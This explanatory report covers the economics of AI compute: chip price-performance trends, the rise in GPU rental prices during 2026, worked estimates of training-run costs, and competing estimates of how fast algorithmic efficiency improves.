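# How Falling Compute and Data Prices Affect AI Capabilities and Risk

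## What does it mean for compute and data to get cheaper?

Developers make modern artificial intelligence (AI) models from computing power, data and methods. Compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, is the largest expense at the leading AI companies. Since the early 2010s, new generations of chips have offered more and more compute per dollar, and researchers have found methods that reach a given result with less of it. Many forecasts of AI progress, and many arguments about its dangers, assume that both trends will continue. But "the price of AI" can refer to several different quantities, and in 2026 some of them were falling while others rose, so a claim that AI is getting cheaper means little unless it is clear which price is meant.

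### How a model is trained and run

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The parameters start out random. During training, software runs text through the network, compares the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this over trillions of tokens and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference,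 and it uses compute every time, with more needed when the model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a common approximation for the compute of a training run, 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more operations. So a model with 290 billion parameters that learns from 5.8 trillion tokens (20 tokens per parameter, a popular rule of thumb) needs about 6 × 2.9 × 10^11 × 5.8 × 10^12, or 10^25 FLOP.

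Developers pay for runs of this size because the returns have been predictable. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text it did not see in training. Researchers have found that loss falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as compute, dataset size and model size grow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these laws let a developer estimate the gain from doubling the dataset, for example, before committing to an expensive run. The model and dataset have to grow together, because training a large model on too little text wastes some of the compute.

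Lower loss matters because it tends to come with greater ability. Mertens and colleagues compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. Among models of the same period and developer type, ten times the training compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance differences among the top-scoring models, but only 32% across all 809, because smaller models differ widely in specialisation and fine-tuning. These are correlations among released models, not experimental results, and the data end in early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Compute is still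 important, but pre-training now accounts for less of the compute that matters.

### Five prices

| Quantity | Unit | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of chip performance | dollars per FLOP/s | falling |
| Rental price of a chip | dollars per chip-hour | rising |
| Cost of training to a fixed ability | dollars per run | falling |
| Price of using a model of fixed ability | dollars per task or test | falling |
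| A developer's total bill | dollars per year | rising |

Computing can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI. Hardware price-performance is the computing speed per dollar spent on chips. Epoch AI found that it rose by about 49% a year across all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The estimate relies on the peak speeds in chips' specifications, which real workloads do not reach.

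Many chip users rent rather than buy, and rental prices depend on the supply of existing machines. An index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, up 4.6% in thirty days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026); the median advertised rate was $3.53. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents on one-year contracts and attributed it to a surge in demand for Anthropic's Claude models, for open models and from newly funded AI companies. So an ageing chip became more expensive to rent while the newest chips offered more performance per dollar to anyone who could get them. The higher rents benefited owners. Someone who bought an H100 for $26,000, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and rented it out around the clock at $2.74 an hour would earn back the purchase price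 in about 13 months, not counting the costs of electricity, networking and the building.

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability depends on training methods as well as chips. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, cost about $43,000 in computing time. According to a calculation quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model in January 2026 that beat GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests for about $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is very weak by 2026 standards, and the cost of training stronger models may not fall at the same rate.

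Someone who only wants to use a model pays for inference, and the price of inference has fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled current and historical prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. It found that the price of reaching a given score had dropped by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

Developers' total spending has risen because the quantity they buy has grown faster than any of these prices has fallen. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more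 efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The article also describes compute costs as "plummeting", by which Axios meant that better chips and software were lowering the cost of a unit of work. H100 rents still rose by 40% that year, but they measure the price of an hour on one particular machine.

### From dollars to FLOP to performance

One identity ties the cost of a training run to these quantities:

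**training cost = FLOP needed / FLOP per dollar**

An AI ability gets cheaper when better hardware or lower rents increase the compute a dollar buys, or when better methods reduce the compute the ability requires. Karpathy's GPT-2 figures show both effects. The original run used 32 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours, at $8 per chip-hour. The 2026 run used eight chips for about three hours, or 24 chip-hours, at roughly $3 per chip-hour. Most of the saving came from the 220-fold drop in chip-hours, to which faster chips and better methods both contributed.

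The identity also explains why the largest runs keep getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports, although the two trends cover different periods. The companies behind these runs, the frontier developers, are buying more FLOP each year to get a better model, rather than buying the same ability for less money.

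Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the same relationship into functions. Let *i* be the dollars invested in training compute, *b* the compute budget in FLOP, and *p* the performance of the finished model. Then:

- hardware turns dollars into FLOP: *b* = f_h(*i*)
- algorithms turn FLOP into performance: *p* = f_a(*b*)
- compute efficiency is the composition of the two: *p* = f_c(*i*) = f_a(f_h(*i*))

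Here f_h stands for hardware price-performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. Both improve with time, so f_c does too, and the same investment yields higher performance. Inverting the functions gives the cost identity. The FLOP needed for performance *p* is the inverse of f_a at *p*, and if every dollar buys the same number of FLOP, dividing by that number gives the dollars needed. Hardware and algorithmic gains therefore multiply. If new methods cut the FLOP needed to a third in one year while FLOP per dollar rises by half, the cost falls to 1/(3 × 1.5), or 22% of what it was. Pilz and colleagues derive an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given performance, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys higher performance.

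In their simple model, Pilz and colleagues assume that the developer has enough training data and the engineers to use the compute well. They define performance as something directly measurable, such as loss, and distinguish it from capabilities, such as being able to solve coding problems, which may appear abruptly as performance gradually improves. The cost of reaching a given loss can therefore fall steadily while the cost of a particular skill drops suddenly, from more than anyone could pay to an amount many can afford.

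Researchers often express algorithmic gains as effective compute, which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25. This measure works well only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which Epoch AI warns may not hold. The term "algorithmic" can also be misleading because most estimates include gains from better training data, which reduce the FLOP needed just as a better algorithm does. Developers therefore pay for data but can also use better data to reduce the compute they need.

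### The cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a run uses 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, but chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips. We assume each chip averages 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

- 10^25 FLOP / (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^10 / 3,600 ≈ 7 million chip-hours
- 7 million chip-hours × $2.74 ≈ $19 million

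Each dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in about 29 days, and at the advertised median price of $3.53 per chip-hour, it would cost between $24 million and $25 million.

The training of DeepSeek's V3 model suggests that 40% is somewhat high. The Chinese company used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates that the run took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which at 40% of 10^15 FLOP/s should have taken only about 2 million chip-hours. At the speed implied by DeepSeek's hours, the 10^25 run would need nearly 10 million chip-hours and cost about $26 million. The method gets the order of magnitude right but can't be expected to be more precise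 than that.

The rent covers only the successful run. Developers also pay for runs that fail and have to restart, and for many smaller runs to test ideas before the final one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that its total excludes earlier research and experiments, but people who repeat the $5.6 million figure tend to leave this out. Company-wide spending gives an idea of the other costs. Working from press reports of Anthropic's projections, Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly $9.7 billion the company spent in 2025, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose stock-market listing required detailed accounts, spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research and training compute in the first half of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost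 of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers also spend money on data. They pay for text licences, people to write and grade examples, compute to generate synthetic data with other models, and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises while software scores the results). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on these. There is no common unit, like the FLOP for compute, to track what they get for the money.

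## Are AI chips getting cheaper to buy and to rent?

AI chips kept getting cheaper to buy per unit of computing speed, but rents rose in 2026 because demand for computing time grew faster than the supply of both old and new machines. The evidence on purchase prices is stronger than the evidence on rents, though its headline figure needs some explanation.

### What a dollar spent on chips buys

Epoch AI arrived at its growth rate of 49% a year by looking at what companies actually bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the performance of the chips sold and divided by what buyers spent on them:

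**performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)**

The sums cover 24 types of chip, and a widely sold chip affects the result more than a better chip that few companies bought. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of the period and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which means a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

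The growth was uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because most of the money went on Nvidia's H100, whose price hardly changed. Then Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation. A GB200 gives about 1.75 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and a GB300 about 2.3 times. These two chips' share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled over the same period. Once most buyers had switched, it rose by only 2–3% between the last two quarters of 2025. Because so much of the growth came in one step, the estimated annual rate depends a good deal on where the series starts and stops. It is about 40% when calculated from the first and last quarters alone, against 49% for the trend through all twelve.

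Another weakness of the estimate is that Epoch AI uses one price per chip, except for the H100, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023 and slightly lower in each of the next two years. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on financial contracts for computing, reports that H100 prices rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. A single yearly price doesn't show swings of that size. The figures also leave out the cost of servers, networking and buildings.

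The low prices that Epoch AI uses for Google's and Amazon's chips raise the market's average performance per dollar, but they don't explain its growth. Both companies design their own chips, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would pay. That makes Google's TPU v6e look 2.5 times as good per dollar as a GB300. But performance per dollar for Nvidia's main chips alone (the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300) grew by about 46% a year between the first and last quarters, compared with 40% for the whole market.

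Epoch AI has also published a lower growth rate, 37% a year, probably based on its comparison of leading data-centre chips at their release prices. The comparison adds an eighth of the cost of an eight-chip server to each chip, corrects for inflation with a producer price index instead of consumer prices, and does not weight chips by how many companies bought. It also covers years before the H100, so the Blackwell jump affects the result less. The 37% is therefore closer to the long-run improvement in the best available server, while the 49% is closer to the improvement in the average purchase over three unusual years.

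A third estimate falls between them. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Together, these trends imply that speed per dollar grew roughly 41% a year. For planning, 40% a year is a reasonable single figure, though the gains come in jumps.

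### What renters paid in 2026

Renting an H100 cost a little under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data reported in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The hourly price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. A rival index from Ornn Data shows larger rises for the newer chips by late October. The table compares Ornn's figures with the advertised prices of one rental company, Nebius. Both sets come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, which took Ornn's figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

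| Chip | Change in rent, January to late October 2026 | Nebius price per hour before 1 October | Nebius price per hour from 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | up, no figure given | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | +35% | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 (2024) | +160% | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | +120% | $7.15 | $8.50 |

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has an interest in showing strong demand, but its figure fits other evidence, at least for the H100. A 35% rise to $2.74, the price EconoTimes reported for completed rentals in mid-October, implies a January price of about $2.03, close to Silicon Data's number. The indices agree less well on Blackwell, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Ornn priced an hour on a Blackwell chip at $2.75 in February and $4.08 in April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, well below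 Silicon Data's January figure.

Some published figures for changes in rents are probably wrong. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports increases since January ranging from 9% for the A100 to 143% for the H200. Andreessen Horowitz gave the same range for how far rents exceeded what they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. The article also says that H100 and B200 rents fell early in the year to about 23% below their January level, then recovered in the spring. The 23% figure may reflect the same confusion, but a low point in February would fit Ornn's Blackwell figures.

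The price also depends on where and how a customer rents. Specialist rental companies, often called neoclouds, charge much less than the largest cloud providers. *AquiLLM* (2026) found H100s at $1.99 to $3.49 an hour on the neocloud RunPod in September, and at $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. *Spotlight* (2026) reports that list prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft averaged $10.08 an hour per H100 in June, while "spot" capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, averaged $2.87. The 10^25 FLOP run priced earlier would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour and $70 million at $10.08.

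Chips are often unavailable at the low spot price. *ShuntServe* (2026) monitored one Amazon cloud region for six days in March and found spot H100s available only 28.64% of the time. It never found a B200. Large customers rarely pay list price, so advertised rates mainly show what a new customer without a contract would pay.

Rents rose in China too. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* reported in September that the highest monthly rent quoted for an eight-chip H100 server had risen from 83,000 to 85,000 yuan, and attributed the increase mainly to demand for inference.

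Rents showed small signs of a pause in October. The index of completed H100 rentals fell 1.8% in the week to 16 October. On 19 October, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported a fourth trading day with no change in any of its 19 indices. These readings end too early to show whether rents eased in late November. On 18 November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

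### Why rents rose while chips improved

The demand came largely from AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can use far more tokens than a person asking a chatbot a question. Traffic through OpenAI's developer interface grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that The Decoder summarised. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) wrote that by August agent workloads dominated the traffic of models in commercial use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that token demand was growing much faster than the world's inference capacity.

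Supply could not respond quickly. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that three companies make, and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified memory and packaging, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks of 2025. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, also manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. A new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and Fortune (2026) reports that manufacturers hesitate to build because they would still have to pay for the factories if demand collapsed. Finished chips also need a data centre with electricity. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Wall Street Journal in the spring that customers had already claimed the power available through 2026.

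Nvidia's pricing adds to what renters pay, though it's harder to say by how much. *AI Token Futures Market* puts the company's share of the high-end chip market above 80% and argues that Nvidia's decisions largely set prices. Epoch AI's figure for late 2025 is lower, at 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon build for themselves. With such a large share, Nvidia can keep part of the gain from a better chip by charging more for it. But high margins can't explain why rents have risen on machines that Nvidia sold years ago. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of agents, memory, power and margins on rents, and the rental indices don't contain the information to do it.

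A shortage also explains how an old chip can become more expensive while new ones offer better value. If new chips were plentiful, an H100 would have to compete with them on the cost of finished work, and its rent would fall with each new generation. When every new chip already has a customer, people who can't get one bid for older chips, and the rent depends on what the next customer in the queue will pay. At Nebius, a B200 cost 1.86 times as much as an H100 before October, and 1.89 times as much after an increase that raised both hourly prices by nearly a fifth. Both before and after the increase, the B200 was the better value if it finished the job in a little over half the time an H100 took.

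The increase in rent had little to do with the owner's costs. The purchase price of an H100, spread over six years, comes to about 50 cents an hour, and an increase in rent on a machine already installed is mostly profit.

### Who avoids the higher rents

Many users of AI chips don't pay the market rent. World Journal noted that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in 2024 or 2025 were paying less than the going rate in August 2026. They will face the new rates when they renew. Longer leases can also be cheaper. The Chinese provider behind the October quote in Shanghai Metals Market's report asked 84,000 yuan a month per server on a five-year lease, while a one-year lease elsewhere in China cost 87,000.

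A long lease suits a company that can predict its needs and borrow against them, but it is a burden for a small one. Small customers have also lost some choice over lease length. Towards the end of 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers, up from one year. A start-up that signs such a contract during a shortage also takes on the risk that rents will fall before the contract ends.

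Companies that own their chips are even better protected from the shortage. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has a further advantage because it pays its suppliers' prices for its own chips instead of Nvidia's prices. But when these companies use a chip themselves, they give up the higher rent that the shortage would let them charge for it.

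Paying more did not always get companies enough computing power. In the 90 days to 8 April 2026, Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95% of the time, and some business customers left over the outages. Established cloud companies aim for 99.99%. OpenAI announced the end of its video app Sora, partly to free computing power for other products, and several companies limited subscribers' usage. When sellers ration computing in this way, recorded rents understate how scarce it is.

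Some academics pay nothing directly to use AI chips. The astronomy group in *AquiLLM* ran its system on an H100 from a grant-funded national programme. The group's costs didn't rise with market prices, but the size of its allocation limited what it could do.

### Why FLOP per dollar misleads for inference

So far "performance" has meant arithmetic speed, which is a reasonable measure for training, but inference also depends on memory. When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens in parallel, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it can go. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the earlier text from memory. The arithmetic units are idle much of the time while this happens. The problem is worse for agents because the chip also has to fetch a long record of their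 previous steps.

Over the long run, memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and speed of the memory on Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Given the trend they found in release prices, memory size and speed per dollar grew by about 7% a year, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. Memory limits how fast the cost of serving a model can fall, so a forecast based on FLOP per dollar alone would greatly overstate the decline.

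Specifications have also understated the gains from recent chips. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared racks of the two Blackwell chips running a large DeepSeek model. Based on the specifications, the GB300 would be at most 1.5 times as fast for 1.2 times the cost, or 1.25 times the performance per dollar. The best measured result was 2.31 times. Specification sheets don't list one of the GB300's advantages, which is that its larger memory allows an efficient way of spreading the model across the rack that did not fit on the GB200.

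Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to capture such effects. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in a typical agent task, where the model holds 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and handles about 1,000 new ones per request. It accounts for memory size and speed, the connections between chips, and support for low-precision numbers. By this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

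Both numbers describe the total stock, so they reflect more chips as well as better ones. Their ratio tells us more about cost. For each unit of peak arithmetic, the stock could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), iXBT's account of the index, explains that most of the change came from Blackwell, which supplied 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak arithmetic. The index counts one GB300 as eight H200s, so even if a GB300 cost twice as much as an H200, it would do four times as much agent work per dollar.

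The index doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If the error is similar for other chips, comparisons between chips still hold, but one check isn't enough to show that. The eightfold increase in inference capacity from the H200 to the GB300 is unlikely to repeat soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to offer about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300.

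### What would bring rents down

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Google has begun selling some of its chips to outside customers, which could reduce Nvidia's profit margins. Housing and powering the chips is slower, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. For rents to fall, supply would have to grow faster than demand from AI agents, but as of May 2026 the gap between demand and supply was widening.

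Rents could also fall because demand weakens. By October investors were selling shares in neoclouds because they worried about the companies' debts and about whether spending on AI would pay off. If investors lost confidence, AI companies would have less money to rent chips, which would push rents down, but neoclouds that could no longer borrow would install fewer chips, which would push rents up. Rents would probably fall at first, because the chips already installed would still be available.

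Analysts at Bank of America expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2029. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight, and there is no good market price to check them against. *AI Token Futures Market* argues that a standard futures contract for chips is hard to design, partly because Nvidia replaces its products every 18 to 24 months and a chip could be obsolete by the delivery date. Chips sold in 2028 will probably do more work per dollar than those sold in 2025, but rents are hard to predict even a few months out. Ornn's Blackwell price rose 48% in two months of 2026, and H200 rents jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and were climbing again by October.

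## How fast is the cost of training a model of a given ability falling?

Chip rents rose in 2026, so training a model of a given ability on the same rented chips became cheaper only if it took much less compute, which it probably did. By most estimates, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year, though the data behind them are poor and experiments with very small models show a factor of only about 1.6. The estimates disagree partly because of error and partly because the rate differs between training a hobbyist's model, copying last year's best system and building next year's best system.

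### Two ways of measuring algorithmic efficiency

The simpler method is to pick a test score, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line drawn through these models is the yearly fall in compute. This method doesn't require a theory of how models improve, but it assumes that the score means the same thing for old and new models, that the dataset includes the models that reached the score with the least compute, and that the first model didn't waste an unusual amount of compute.

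The choice of score can also change the answer greatly. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a factor of about 3 a year. At 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, a factor of more than 200,000 a year.

The second method fits a statistical model of compute, ability and time to many AI models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard scaling law:

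**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants to estimate. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. If a year of progress makes each parameter worth 1.5 old ones and each token worth two, a developer can reach the same loss with N/1.5 parameters and D/2 tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the run takes a third of the compute. This method uses far more data than fitting a line through a few record-holding models, but it assumes that progress is smooth, that every developer has equally good methods in a given year, and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs.

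### The estimates

Ho and colleagues applied their model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or factors of about 1.8 to 6.3 a year, but a later recalculation with updated data widened it to factors of 1.5 to 64 a year. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in 2023 and it covers only pre-training.

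*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put results from many tests on one scale and assumed that ability = k × log(compute) + b. The slope k comes from families of models that a developer trained with similar methods at different sizes, and b represents the quality of the methods. The rise in b over time implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, but the estimate ranges from 2 to 50 depending on which family is used to calculate k. As a check, the paper also used the record-holder method, which gave a middle value of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

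A third statistical estimate measures ability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The research organisation METR collects these data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates how fast compute would have had to grow to explain the rise in time horizons alone, then subtracts the actual growth in compute, leaving a factor of 3.5 a year (confidence interval 1.9 to 37).

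The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher applied the record-holder method to models from 2023 to 2025, measuring ability with an index of ten benchmarks. The median across score levels was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was close to 60. For the following year, Scher expected a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

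One of Scher's checks shows how such a high figure can arise. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher on the index. That elevenfold reduction is equivalent to a factor of nearly 50 a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the saving in training was therefore offset by the extra tokens generated in use.

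Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This guess includes post-training, for which there is hardly any public compute data. Ho warned that his guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Evidence | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training | about 3 | 1.5–64 |
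| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR time horizons | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | combined benchmarks, statistical model | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | record-holders, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2–200 (around Scher's guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI | review of earlier estimates | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others are personal judgements or the spread between model families.

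### What could be wrong with them

Developers train for popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data more often as a benchmark ages. Both may raise newer models' scores, making them look more capable for their compute than they are and inflating the estimates of progress. Ho thought this called for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models also improve on tasks outside the benchmarks.

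Missing compute data could bias the result in either direction. Several leading developers don't publish how much compute they use, so Scher had to leave out models such as OpenAI's o1. If o1 reached a given score before the first model on Scher's list did, and with less compute, the true trend line starts lower and falls more slowly. If the missing model is recent and used little compute, the true line falls faster.

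The record-holder method can also overstate progress when the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed. At one score level, Scher's line began with xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, by Epoch AI's estimate. The line for this level implied a factor of 30,000 a year, although methods had not improved that much in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the better figure to use.

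The statistical models have a different weakness, which Whitfill (2025) describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. They assume that all developers have equally good methods. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the models attribute their success to the data and underestimate progress in methods. If good methods instead let a developer compete with a smaller run, the models overestimate that progress.

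There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. Their fit gives a value of about 0.04 for the exponent β, which measures how strongly loss responds to more data, while experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37. Because β is in the denominator of their exponential rate of progress, a first-pass correction would divide that rate by nine, reducing a factor of 2.7 a year to about 1.12. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the two results could differ for many reasons. The correction is probably too large, but Ho has called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

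Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the cost of training falls by a factor of about 4 a year. *The Price of Progress* found a factor of about 3 a year for open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The two figures are close, but they don't confirm each other because, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, Amodei's is about training models and the other is about running them.

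The case for "several times a year" rests on many weak estimates, but one simple comparison supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year. A sustained factor of 60 looks unlikely because the weighted average depends heavily on a few models.

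### Gains that grow with scale

Large yearly gains in training efficiency are hard to reconcile with what researchers changed. A tenfold gain each year would mean a nearly millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Two likely explanations are better training data and a few methods that save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

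In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find where the gains came from. They swapped older components, one at a time, into a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved it by less than 1.05. The gains also overlapped, so four changes that should together have given a factor of 3.43 gave only 1.33. Even including estimates from other papers, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100, against the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for roughly the same period.

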